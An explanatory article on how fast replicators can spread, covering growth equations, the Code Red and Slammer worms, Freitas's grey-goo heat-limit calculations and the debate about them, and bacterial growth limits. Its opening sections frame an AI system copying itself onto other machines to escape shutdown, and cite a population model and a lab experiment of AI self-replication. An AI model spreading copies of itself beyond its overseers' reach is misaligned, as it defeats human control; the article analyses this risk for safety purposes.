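# Physical and network limits on how fast replicators can spread

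## How populations of copies grow and what can slow them

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Bacteria are the most familiar example, and computer worms, which are programs that send themselves from machine to machine over a network, are another. Engineers have described, but not built, molecule-sized machines that would build copies of themselves from whatever material was around them. The newest candidate is an AI system that gains access to a computer, installs itself there, starts running and repeats the process. AI safety researchers study this case because a program running on thousands of machines in unlisted places is much harder to get rid of than one running in a single known data centre, which people can easily switch off.

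How much harder this is depends largely on how fast the population grows. If it doubles every hour, one copy becomes a million in less than a day. If it doubles every six months, the same growth takes ten years. Every replicator eventually runs into limits, which for AI copies could be hardware, network bandwidth, money, or detection and removal. It is still unclear which would limit growth first, but studying the older replicators helps because the same few equations describe them all.

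### Exponential growth and doubling time

Call the number of copies N. Each copy makes new ones at a rate b, and a share d of the copies dies, fails or gets shut down per unit of time. That share is the loss rate. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d)N

N appears on the right side of the equation because every copy also makes copies. As long as b and d stay constant, the solution is N(t) = N(0)·e^((b − d)t). This is exponential growth, in which the population multiplies by the same factor over equal stretches of time. The difference b − d is the net growth rate, usually written r. The doubling time is (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r, so a population with a net growth rate of 0.1 per day doubles about every 6.9 days.

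One copy becomes a million after about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The microbiologist Jacques Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, urged colleagues to plot growth on a base-2 logarithmic scale because each unit on the axis is then one doubling. Counting in doublings shows how little the starting number matters. Starting with a thousand copies instead of one saves about ten doublings, which is ten hours if the population doubles hourly and ten months if it doubles monthly. Halving the doubling time would save as much time on the way to a million copies.

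Losses lengthen the doubling time slightly at first, then sharply as the loss rate approaches the copying rate. With no losses, a replicator that makes one new copy per day on average doubles every 17 hours and reaches a million copies in two weeks. If half the population disappears per day (d = 0.5), reaching a million takes four weeks. At d = 0.9 it takes four and a half months, and just above d = 1 the population shrinks instead. A defender who removes copies at half the rate they appear therefore delays the million by only two weeks, and most of the possible delay comes from the last few percent of effort.

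Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the same accounting to AI copies. Each copy tries to set up more copies and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing population is lost during each attempt. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ. If a success adds two copies and a fifth of the population is lost per attempt, more than one attempt in ten must succeed for the population to grow.

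These equations describe averages, but chance matters a great deal while there are only a few copies. If copying and loss happen at random moments, with b = 1 and d = 0.9, the line descended from a single copy has a 90% chance of dying out. With ten starting copies, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 35%. This lower risk of extinction is the only advantage of starting with more copies besides the doublings it saves.

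A population's doubling time equals the time one copy needs to make another only when every copy takes exactly the same time, makes one new copy and then continues copying. If copying instead happens at random intervals that average an hour, the population doubles every 42 minutes, because the early copies are already making more while slower ones are unfinished. Freitas (2000) draws a related distinction for molecular machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. If each finished component starts working immediately, the population grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is the copying time. If each machine waits until it is complete, the population grows as 2^(t/τ). After ten copying times, the first formula gives a factor of 22,000 and the second about 1,000.

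In bacteria, the generation time and the population's doubling time are nearly equal. *Statistics and simulation of growth of single bacterial cells*, which tracks individual cells, gives a generation time of 71 minutes and a doubling time of 70. The gap is much larger for replicators that place many copies at once. For example, a replicator that seeds eight new hosts every three hours doubles every hour. Epidemiologists use the relation R₀ = e^(rT), where R₀ is the number of new cases each case causes, r is the exponential growth rate, and T is the time between one generation of cases and the next. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies this relation to both viruses.

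### How fast and how large

No population keeps a constant growth rate for long. The simplest correction is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst published it in 1838. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, credit Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed with popularising it and note that Carlson had demonstrated the pattern in yeast by 1913. When the population is at 1% of K, each copy still multiplies at 99% of full speed. At 90% of K it multiplies at a tenth of full speed. The result is an S-shaped curve that flattens at saturation, the point where the population has used up most of the hosts, food or capacity it can reach. Going from 1% of the ceiling to half of it takes fewer than seven of the original doubling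 times.

The Code Red I worm, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001 by trying internet addresses at random, is an unusually clean example of logistic growth. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a logistic curve to hourly records of the worm's probes at one site. Early on, each compromised server infected about 1.8 others per hour, so the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes. The curve flattened a few hours before the worm's built-in shut-off, so the worm had already infected most of the servers it could reach.

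In the curve, r governs how fast the population grows and K how large it can get. Monod likewise treated the growth rate and total growth of his bacterial cultures as different constants. When one nutrient was scarce, total growth was proportional to the amount of it. Purple bacteria given 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 milligrams of acetate per millilitre grew to 0.18, 0.36, 0.70 and 1.12 milligrams. But once a nutrient is reasonably plentiful, adding more hardly raises the growth rate.

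Still, a population's growth rate and ceiling can share causes. Marshall, Cameron and Loreau (2023), in *Relationships between intrinsic population growth rate, carrying capacity and metabolism*, rewrite the logistic equation so that growth per head is r − αN, where α measures how strongly each extra individual holds back the rest. The ceiling is then K = r/α, not a fixed property of the place. If r = 3 and α = 0.06, the population settles at 50. If a higher death rate lowers r to 2, it settles at about 33. In this model, steady removal that doesn't wipe out a population still slows its growth and leaves it smaller.

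Marshall and colleagues gathered more than 69,000 estimates of growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K) from five microbial species in 36 environments. Faster-growing strains reached smaller final populations in 29 of the environments and larger ones in only four. They argue that this is probably because fast growth requires a faster metabolism, so each cell uses up more of what its neighbours need.

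When the Code Red worm became active again on 1 August, its code was unchanged, but each infected server now found only about 0.7 others per hour. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level, so random probes hit one less often. Patching had reduced both the number of servers the worm could infect and the speed at which it spread. It will have both effects on any replicator that has to search blindly for hosts, but not on one that works from a list.

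The logistic curve also doesn't always describe how growth ends. Monod observed that bacterial cultures often grow at full speed until something runs out, with a slowing-down phase too short to notice. A replicator still growing exponentially may therefore be far from its ceiling or one doubling away, and you can't tell which from the growth curve alone.

### Five kinds of limit

Copying takes time even when everything needed is available. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the time living things take to reproduce rises with the fourth root of body mass, so an organism 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. For an AI system, duplicating a file is easier than the other steps Crawley and Tanaka list, which are finding an opportunity, getting access, obtaining the model and a computer to run it, configuring the new copy and checking that it works.

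Replicators also need material or hosts. A bacterium needs nutrients, a computer worm needs computers with a particular flaw, and an AI copy needs a machine, stolen or rented, with enough memory and processing power. A shortage can slow copying long before stopping it. Freitas compared published designs for molecular machines with the make-up of living tissue and found that a shortage of sulphur might make copying take up to 41 times longer.

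Energy supply and waste heat also limit how fast replicators can spread. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of molecular machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If enough of these machines worked at once, they would overheat the living matter they were consuming. AI copies also need electricity and cooling, but a working data centre already has both, so for AI this limit is mostly part of the hardware limit.

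Copies also have to reach new places, and a population that can expand only at its edge does not grow exponentially. A disc that widens at constant speed covers an area proportional to the square of the time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The starting number does matter here: in Freitas's estimate, a hundred evenly spaced release sites cut the time needed to cover the Earth to a tenth. Computer networks have no such edge, since almost any machine can contact any other, but their capacity is finite, and the Slammer worm reached that limit in 2003. The speed of spread also depends heavily on the size of the payload, the data that must reach a new host for a copy to work there. A worm can often attempt a break-in with a few hundred bytes, whereas a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, run from gigabytes to terabytes.

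Removal is the only one of the five limits that works through d. Immune systems, software patches, cancelled accounts and unplugged servers can all remove copies, and so can running out of money for computing. Freitas ranked human readiness to stop the machines above all the physical limits on his list.

Replicators that copy faster may also lose more copies for each one they make. Nakaoka and Wakamoto (2017), in *Aging, mortality, and the fast growth trade-off of Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, followed more than 1,500 lineages of yeast cells in each experiment under a microscope. In a rich medium at 34°C, the cells divided at a rate of 0.00894 per minute and died at a rate of 0.00011 per minute, or about 80 divisions per death. In a poorer, cooler medium, they divided half as fast, with more than 200 divisions per death. Freitas expects something similar of molecular machines for a different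 reason, which is that faster copying gives off more heat and so makes them easier to detect early.

### The slowest step, and how it changes

When copying takes several steps in a row, the slowest step largely sets the pace. Suppose an AI copy spends nine hours finding a machine it can enter, 50 minutes transferring its weights and ten minutes starting up. Halving the search time would shorten this ten-hour cycle by 45%, while making the transfer instant would shorten it by only 8%. Biologists have used this idea since 1905, when Blackman formulated the law of limiting factors while studying photosynthesis (Royal Society of Chemistry, *Rate of photosynthesis*).

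Monod thought his colleagues relied too heavily on the idea of a "master reaction", a single reaction that controls the overall rate. He argued that a reaction can do this only if it is far slower than all the others, which is improbable in a cell with hundreds or thousands of linked reactions. The same caution applies to AI copies. If search, transfer and start-up each took about three hours, none would be the bottleneck, and speeding up any one of them would help only modestly.

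The factor that limits growth can also change as the population grows. Monod observed that *E. coli* short of carbon dioxide went through three or four exponential phases, each with its own rate, apparently as the cells used up one internal reserve after another.

Freitas's calculation has a much sharper switch, from growth limited by copying time to growth limited by heat. His machines copy themselves every 100 seconds, and he supposes that their waste heat must not push the Earth's average temperature above 27°C. At first the heat is negligible, and the population doubles about 95 times in under three hours. The machines then amount to 0.001% of the mass of all living things, and they reach the heat limit. After that, the population can build only a fixed mass per second, however many machines there are, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The remaining 17 or so doublings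 take about seven months, whereas at the original rate they would have taken less than half an hour.

A measured doubling time is therefore of little use without the population size at which it was measured. The obstacle that slows an AI copy's spread to a second machine may not be the one that slows a population's spread to its millionth.

### What the evidence consists of

The kind of evidence varies by replicator. For molecular machines, there are only calculations. Freitas worked from known chemistry and physics, so his upper limits are more trustworthy than his copying times, which depend on designs nobody has built. For bacteria, microbiologists have measured growth, death and final population size many thousands of times under controlled conditions. The evidence for computer worms falls in between, because researchers observed real outbreaks, but only through probes arriving at a few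 monitored networks, and had to infer the rest with a model. The Code Red model, for instance, leaves out patching during the outbreak and treats every infected server as equally fast.

Research on AI copies includes laboratory experiments, estimates of hardware and cost, and population models. *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (Live Science, 2026) reports on an experiment by the research group Palisade. One expert quoted in the article accepted that the capability now exists but considered it less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords. Such experiments can show whether a copy succeeds and how long it takes, which helps estimate b. They provide much less information about d, because a test network seldom has an administrator trying to remove the intruder. Crawley and Tanaka present their equations as a toy model, not a forecast. They assume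 that computers and credentials never run short, and they say researchers still need to measure the rate at which people shut down unauthorised copies, among other numbers.

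## Calculations of how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere

Nobody has built a molecule-sized machine that copies itself, so every estimate of how fast one could spread assumes a particular design. The engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced the term nanotechnology for machines that build products atom by atom. In it, he warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

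In April 2000 Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, noted that nobody had yet systematically assessed the risk of self-replicating machines consuming the living environment, a scenario he called global ecophagy. He calculated that the machines could copy themselves fast enough to do this in a few hours, but that their waste heat would slow the process to months and make them easy to detect. The figure of a few hours follows simply from his assumptions, but his claims about waste heat are less well supported, and most of the later debate has been about them.

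### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas began by estimating how small a replicator could plausibly be. Drexler had designed a molecular arm of about 4 million atoms that could pick up and place parts a million times a second. Freitas gave his replicator two of these arms and a simple computer, and estimated that it would need at least 70 million atoms. Its mass would be about one gigadalton, or 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, which is close to estimates for the smallest cell that can live independently.

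If each operation placed one atom, two arms would need 35 seconds to place 70 million atoms. Freitas put the minimum copying time at about 100 seconds. Arms moving a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but he thought this was probably unachievable because the machine would run much hotter and make more mistakes. For comparison, Drexler's general-purpose molecular factory would take about 1,000 seconds to produce its own mass, and the fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes.

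Freitas estimated that all living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg, of which 23% is carbon. The machines he considered would consist largely of diamond-like material, so he assumed the available carbon would limit their total mass to about 1.2 × 10^15 kg, leaving the rest of the biosphere as lifeless sludge. He worried much less about machines that consume rock because ordinary rock, unlike living matter, contains very little usable energy.

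Growing from 1.7 × 10^-18 kg to 1.2 × 10^15 kg takes 109 doublings, and matching the full weight of the biosphere would take 111. At 100 seconds per doubling, either would take about 11,000 seconds, or three hours. Freitas calculated 7,600 seconds because he assumed each finished component could start work before the rest of its machine was complete. He rounded to 10^4 seconds in his conclusions.

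This result depends almost entirely on the copying time and very little on the size of the biosphere. If Freitas had underestimated the available biomass by a factor of ten, the extra growth would take less than six minutes.

### Distance and scarce elements

Machines this small can't fly much faster than the wind carries them, which Freitas took as 10 metres per second. They would need about a month to reach the whole planet from a single release point, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points, and 40 minutes from a million. He imagined aircraft scattering the seed machines like leaflets. Ray Kurzweil's essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* makes the same point: if the seeds have already spread through the biomass, each needs only about 50 doublings to consume the biomass around it, which takes about 90 minutes. Distance would therefore slow the spread from an accident at one laboratory,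 but it gives little protection against somebody who distributes the seeds widely beforehand.

Scarce elements could slow the machines more. In Freitas's worst case, a shortage of sulphur slows copying by a factor of 41. This figure comes from a published design for a gas pump that is 8% sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2% for the human body. Nitrogen could slow copying by a factor of up to 19, and fluorine by up to 26 in designs that use it.

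But even the sulphur shortage only raises the copying time to a little over an hour, so 110 doublings would take about five days. The limit is also weak because the designers of the pump and the other parts in Freitas's comparison weren't trying to make something that could be built from leaves. He expected that a better choice of materials would avoid most of the other shortages.

### The heat limit

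Freitas took his figure of 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram from Drexler, who had assumed that designers would make no special effort to save energy. A machine that releases this much heat and copies itself every 100 seconds gives off a megawatt per kilogram of its mass. A population of 5 × 10^10 kg would produce 5 × 10^16 watts, adding nearly 30% to the 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight the Earth receives.

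To find out how hot this would make the Earth, Freitas used the Stefan-Boltzmann law, by which the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A planet at a steady temperature must radiate as much as it receives. With his values for the Earth's size and surface, the heat the machines may produce at a temperature of T kelvin is

P = (2.8 × 10^7)T⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17 watts

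With no machines, P is zero and the formula gives 281 K, or 8°C. At 300 K (27°C), the machines can produce 5.2 × 10^16 watts, which they reach at a total mass of 5 × 10^10 kg. If building machines takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, this power is enough to build about 5 × 10^8 kg of new machines per second.

Copying speed stops mattering at this point. Machines that copied themselves in one second instead of 100 would reach the heat limit a couple of hours earlier, and would then build at exactly the same rate. What counts is how hot the surroundings may get and how much heat each kilogram costs. Freitas calculated the minimum time for the last doubling under various combinations:

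| Highest average temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6½ weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Above 100°C living things boil, and at around 230°C wood and paper start to burn, so the machines would be destroying their own food.

Two of these cases supply the paper's headline figures. In the 27°C case, the last 17 or so doublings take seven months in total, about twice as long as the final doubling alone. In the 20-month case, the machines grow slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, which he considered close to the warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately. The 20 months cover only the last doubling, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

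Both times also look too long on Freitas's own assumptions. His heat calculation applies 100 megajoules per kilogram to the entire 5 × 10^15 kg biosphere, although he had already capped the machines' mass at the 1.2 × 10^15 kg of available carbon. This gives 5 × 10^23 joules of heat, about five times the energy he says living matter contains. With the carbon cap, building at 5 × 10^8 kg per second takes about 27 days instead of seven months, and the 4°C case takes a little under five months instead of 20. Heat still slows the process from hours to weeks, but there is much less time to react than the paper suggests.

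Some of his simplifications have the opposite effect. He left out greenhouse gases, which would make the planet warmer for the same amount of heat. He also assumed that the ground radiates almost perfectly, and estimated that a more realistic value would add 40% to the times.

### Detection and defence according to Freitas

Freitas concluded that early detection was possible in every scenario he examined. Fast machines run hot, so satellites could detect them. Machines slow enough to stay near the 4°C threshold would give defenders many months. Still slower machines might escape thermal monitoring, but they would need years. He estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass per year to outpace plant regrowth, and he expected direct sampling of soil, water and air to find them.

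He also thought that defenders would have the easier task. They can build up their forces in advance, they don't have to copy themselves while fighting, and wrecking a complex machine takes less energy than building one. He gives a simple condition for defensive machines that don't replicate to hold a replicating population constant:

M(defenders) ≥ (t(destroy)/τ) × M(replicators)

Here t(destroy) is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and τ is the copying time. If these are 10 seconds and 100 seconds, defenders weighing a tenth as much as the replicators can destroy them as fast as they copy themselves. But the replicators double every 100 seconds, so a defense that starts five minutes late needs eight times the mass.

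Most of these advantages disappear if the machines multiply quietly and then stop copying to concentrate on destruction. Freitas considered this the harder case and said only preparation would remain fully effective against it. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage on their own, continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, and a long-term research programme on defences.

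By his calculations, ignoring the time needed to spread out, a single machine becomes a kilogram of machines, giving off a megawatt, after about 98 minutes. It takes another 55 minutes to reach the roughly 10^10 kg that would eventually warm the planet by 4°C. A satellite network that detected the first megawatt would therefore leave less than an hour to start a response before the problem was global. The weeks or months come only after the machines have spread everywhere.

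### Objections to the heat limit

In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney praised the paper for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but disputed several of them. He found the 20-month scenario absurd because its machines escape detection by climate monitoring while eating the entire biosphere, and people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed a change in temperature. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, conceded this in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) and said the purpose was to establish limits, not to describe a likely course of events.

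Finney's more damaging objection was to the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler's estimate was for systems in which saving energy isn't a priority, but a machine trying to stay hidden would need to save it. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the time falls from seven months to about three weeks. With the carbon cap, it falls to under three days.

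Bradbury replied that efficiency conflicts with speed, because a machine that wastes very little energy has to work through nearly reversible steps, which are slow. Living cells mostly move molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but takes time. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, and he expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

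This reply is weaker than it seems, because copying speed matters less once heat is the limit. A machine that uses 10 megajoules per kilogram but needs 1,000 seconds per copy, ten times as long as Freitas assumed, would reach the 27°C limit after about 28 hours and use up the carbon in less than three more days. The faster, more wasteful machine would take about four weeks. On these numbers, the wasteful machine would finish first only if the efficient one took more than roughly six hours per copy. Bradbury makes a better point in saying that nobody has yet shown a concrete way to build such an efficient machine, so 0.1 megajoules is just a theoretical minimum for now.

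Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether the machines would need to convert so much biomass. A forest would die long before machines had converted all its carbon. McCluskey imagined a replicator that turns 10% of the local biomass into copies and stores the rest in a "stomach" for later, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat analysis allows. At the 27°C limit, converting a tenth of the biosphere into machines would take 11 days. If the machines also needed only 10 megajoules per kilogram, it would take a little over one day.

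I find no good answer to this in the exchange.

The limit would then depend on the least energy needed to kill a kilogram of living matter and build the machine that kills it. McCluskey suggested calculating the limit this way, but Freitas's paper does not.

McCluskey also suggested that the machines could move heat from where they are feeding to areas they have already consumed. Freitas had noted that the oceans could absorb all the energy in the biosphere and warm by only about 0.01°C, but 99.98% of the biomass is on land, and air conducts heat badly. If a centimetre of still air covered the machines, consuming the biosphere in 10^4 seconds would require a temperature difference of 7,000°C across that layer, while taking six months would require only 4°C.

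These figures show that heat wouldn't drain away by itself, but they don't rule out machines that pump it. Moving heat between patches of land would prevent local overheating but leave the planet's total heat budget unchanged. Moving it into the deep sea would let the machines exceed that budget, because the planet wouldn't have to radiate the heat away immediately. This would clearly require a lot of pipes and pumps, and McCluskey said he hadn't analysed how much it would change the result.

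### Whether an early warning would help

Finney and McCluskey complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as almost automatic. McCluskey's counterexamples were AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which people often detect early but still fail to stop.

Finney thought the defenders and attackers in Freitas's scenarios were badly mismatched. To protect all plants and animals, Freitas proposed about 10^21 monitoring machines, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres and a power use of about 10 gigawatts, that would enter and inspect each of their cells about once a year. These machines would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers they are meant to stop are less efficient than grass. Finney expected that grey goo could destroy the world many times over before such a system was working.

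In a second reply (2000), Bradbury argued that the defence could start with much simpler equipment. Existing infrared sensors could find small hot spots, and more sophisticated monitoring would develop alongside more sophisticated replicators. He compared the inspecting machines to the human immune system, which patrols the whole body using a few percent of the body's resources. It usually stops a single bacterium, but a large injection of the same bacteria can be deadly.

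The comparison works for a single outbreak. An unsigned message in the same thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), raised the possibility that somebody could first scatter billions of dormant seeds. Defenders might be able to destroy a few hundred hot spots from space, but not billions. Under Freitas's assumptions, the machines' power would also take only about ten minutes to rise from the level that warms the planet by 4°C to the level that brings it to the boiling point of water. His formula supports this, since the required power rises by a factor of 38, or a little over five doublings. Bradbury had objected that deserts, polar regions and oceans have too little biomass or energy for such fast growth, so defenders could place their equipment there. The equipment might survive, but this wouldn't protect the forests.

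Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), an AI theorist who had also commented on the paper before publication, sided with Finney. He thought the defence scenarios were too simple for a real arms race, in which replicators would hide from the monitors or evade the nets. He compared relying on them to concluding that the internet is secure because a computer rejects wrong passwords almost every time.

Bradbury was probably right that preparation matters more than the exact number of months. He expected defenders who had stockpiled suitable weapons to deploy them in days to weeks, and thought 20 months wouldn't help if nobody had taken the threat seriously. But the case for safety then depends on a defence that doesn't exist yet, and on its builders finishing before the attackers do.

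### Machines that live on air

Freitas also examined a replicator that would not consume the biosphere. It would float in the atmosphere, run on sunlight and build copies of itself from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He thought this very difficult but theoretically possible. Carbon is the main bottleneck because carbon dioxide makes up so little of the air. He estimated a copying time of about 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

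Here sunlight limits replication, and the heat limit hardly matters. Starting with a single machine and ignoring the time needed to spread, the population blocks 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later, at 2.0 days. From then on the machines shade one another, so they build at a constant rate and would take another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air.

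Freitas proposed a defence in which a million sites would each launch 88 kg of non-replicating machines. These would spread a mesh around the whole planet and filter the air as they came down. One sweep would take about 24 hours, though he thought that 10,000 times more mesh could cut this to 15 minutes. Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build replicators from these four elements alone. He also hoped it was impossible, because he found Freitas's defence unconvincing. The defenders would also have to remove replicators from the lungs of every animal, and any they missed could start the process again.

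Yudkowsky found a problem with Freitas's speed estimate. Freitas assumed that ultraviolet light would disable a machine by breaking a single chemical bond, so he gave it a graphite shield more than three times as thick as the radius of the working core. The shield makes the machine larger and slower to copy. Assuming such fragility is cautious when showing that a machine could work, but it may underestimate how fast machines could spread, because a sturdier design could be smaller and faster.

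### Later views

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he added that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that factories made of tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of independent replicators. Such a factory might sit on a desk and be about as mobile as a printer. Nobody would therefore have a commercial reason to build a free-living replicator, which would be difficult to do.

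Drexler said he would still have discussed the risks in 1986, but under a less catchy name. He was now concerned about what people would deliberately do with powerful technology, especially in military competition. This addresses the fear of an accident better than the fear of an attack, and Phoenix and Drexler themselves wrote that building dangerous self-replicating nanomachines should be prohibited.

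Freitas took a similar position but continued to discuss the subject. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) repeats his call for a targeted ban combined with early detection, and quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on why an accident is so unlikely. A replicator would need to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computers, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build new machines from them, all in one tiny package. A factory needs only the last of these abilities and part of the control system. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes further safeguards, such as machines that can copy themselves only while receiving broadcast instructions, or only when supplied with an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature.

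The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up the technology altogether. Freitas reports that Joy also called a global shield against replicators so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. Freitas replied that banning all research would fail and would mainly hold back the people working on defences.

Temperature may be a more basic obstacle than any in the 2000 paper. In an undated proposal, *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, Freitas reported early calculations suggesting that the reactions for building diamond atom by atom are very reliable at about −190°C but may go wrong at room temperature. One misplaced atom can ruin the unfinished copy, and a microscopic machine has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. A desktop factory could refrigerate the part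 where these reactions take place, but a replicator feeding on a forest would have to work at the forest's temperature and might never complete a copy. Freitas requested $30,000 to study whether temperature would prevent replication in this way.

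## Measured growth of bacteria in the laboratory and in nature

Bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, as Freitas's machines would, and microbiologists can measure how fast they do it. With plenty of food, warmth and oxygen, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* doubles about every 20 minutes. *Vibrio natriegens*, from salt-marsh mud in the US state of Georgia, takes about half as long. Eagon first reported this rapid growth in 1962, with a doubling time of 9.8 minutes, according to Maida, Bosi and colleagues (2013) in *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759*.

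Researchers usually measure growth by shining light through a liquid culture, which gets cloudier as the mass of cells increases. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and the steepest straight stretch gives the shortest doubling time. *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports doubling times of 12 minutes 4 seconds for *V. natriegens* and 24 minutes 48 seconds for *E. coli* in the same rich medium. Cells that grow longer without dividing can distort such readings, so the researchers also checked the shape of their *V. natriegens* cells under a microscope.

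The best-known doubling times for bacteria are best cases. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* reports that *V. natriegens* has doubled in under ten minutes only for short periods and mainly in rich media. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) lists growth rates in simpler media, where glucose is the main food. These rates correspond to doubling times of 21 to 25 minutes for *V. natriegens* and 55 minutes for a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

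### What sets the minimum doubling time

In *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021) looked for the slowest step in *E. coli* growth by estimating how much protein each process needs. To double in 5,000 seconds, for example, a cell must import about 10^10 carbon atoms. One sugar transporter brings in about 1,200 of these atoms per second, so the cell needs roughly 2,000 transporters. These would cover 1% of its inner membrane, and real cells have several times as many. The estimates for most of the other processes they checked were similar. A cell can usually speed up a slow step by making more of the protein that performs it, which supports Monod's doubts about a single "master reaction".

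Ribosomes, the structures that build all the cell's proteins, are the exception. A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, and another ribosome can join only 15 to 17 of them per second, so it needs seven to eight minutes to make the protein for one more. Adding ribosomes doesn't remove this limit because the cell has to duplicate the added ones too. Belliveau and colleagues write the resulting growth rate as

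λ = r_t Φ_R f_a / L_R

where r_t is the number of amino acids a ribosome joins per second, L_R is the number it contains, Φ_R is the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and f_a is the share of ribosomes at work. A cell made of nothing but busy ribosomes would have Φ_R = f_a = 1. At 17 amino acids per second, its growth rate would be 8.2 per hour. Belliveau and colleagues give the matching doubling time as about seven minutes, but (ln 2)/λ is closer to five, because finished ribosomes start building others while the rest are incomplete.

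Real cells also need proteins for other functions. By the same equation, working ribosomes must make up about a quarter of *E. coli*'s protein for it to double every 20 minutes, and half for it to double every ten.

Only about a third of a ribosome's mass is protein. The rest is RNA, which the cell copies from dedicated genes. *E. coli* has seven sets of these genes per chromosome, and each set yields enough RNA for about one ribosome per second. Seven sets could therefore supply about 8,400 ribosomes in 20 minutes, but Brückner and colleagues report about 70,000 in a cell growing at roughly that speed. The cell gets the extra gene copies it needs from the way it replicates its DNA.

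Copying *E. coli*'s chromosome of 4.6 million DNA letters takes about 40 minutes, yet the cell can double in 20. It does this by starting new rounds of copying before the previous ones finish, so each daughter inherits a chromosome that is already partly duplicated. Belliveau and colleagues calculate the average number of copies of the point where copying starts as 2^(C/T), where T is the doubling time and C is the time from the start of a round to the division it leads to, about 70 minutes. For T = 20 minutes, this gives 11 copies. The genes for ribosomal RNA lie mostly near this point, so the cell has about 11 copies of each and could make roughly 95,000 ribosomes per doubling. It has 70,000, not far below that maximum, so Belliveau and colleagues think the supply of ribosomal RNA limits growth at the fastest rates. *V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets of these genes on its genome, compared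 with seven in *E. coli*.

Ramming and colleagues directly tested whether DNA copying limits growth in *V. natriegens*, which normally has two chromosomes and copies both at once. They fused the chromosomes into one with a single starting point for copying, which should lengthen the copying time from 27 minutes to 43. If copying were the limit, the doubling time would also rise by about 60%. It rose from 12 minutes 4 seconds to 12 minutes 36 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference. The fused strain apparently compensated by running more overlapping rounds of copying.

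A similar fusion in the cholera bacterium had slowed growth by 26%, though probably by interfering with cell division. *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* argues that a cell also grows more slowly when it has too little DNA for its size.

### Why small replicators copy quickly

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* plots replication time against mass for 126 species, from viruses to trees, and fits the line

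t = 1.78 × 10^7 M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. The line gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kg and nearly seven months for a one-kilogram organism. For a machine as light as Freitas's, it gives about 11 minutes, not the 100 seconds he assumed.

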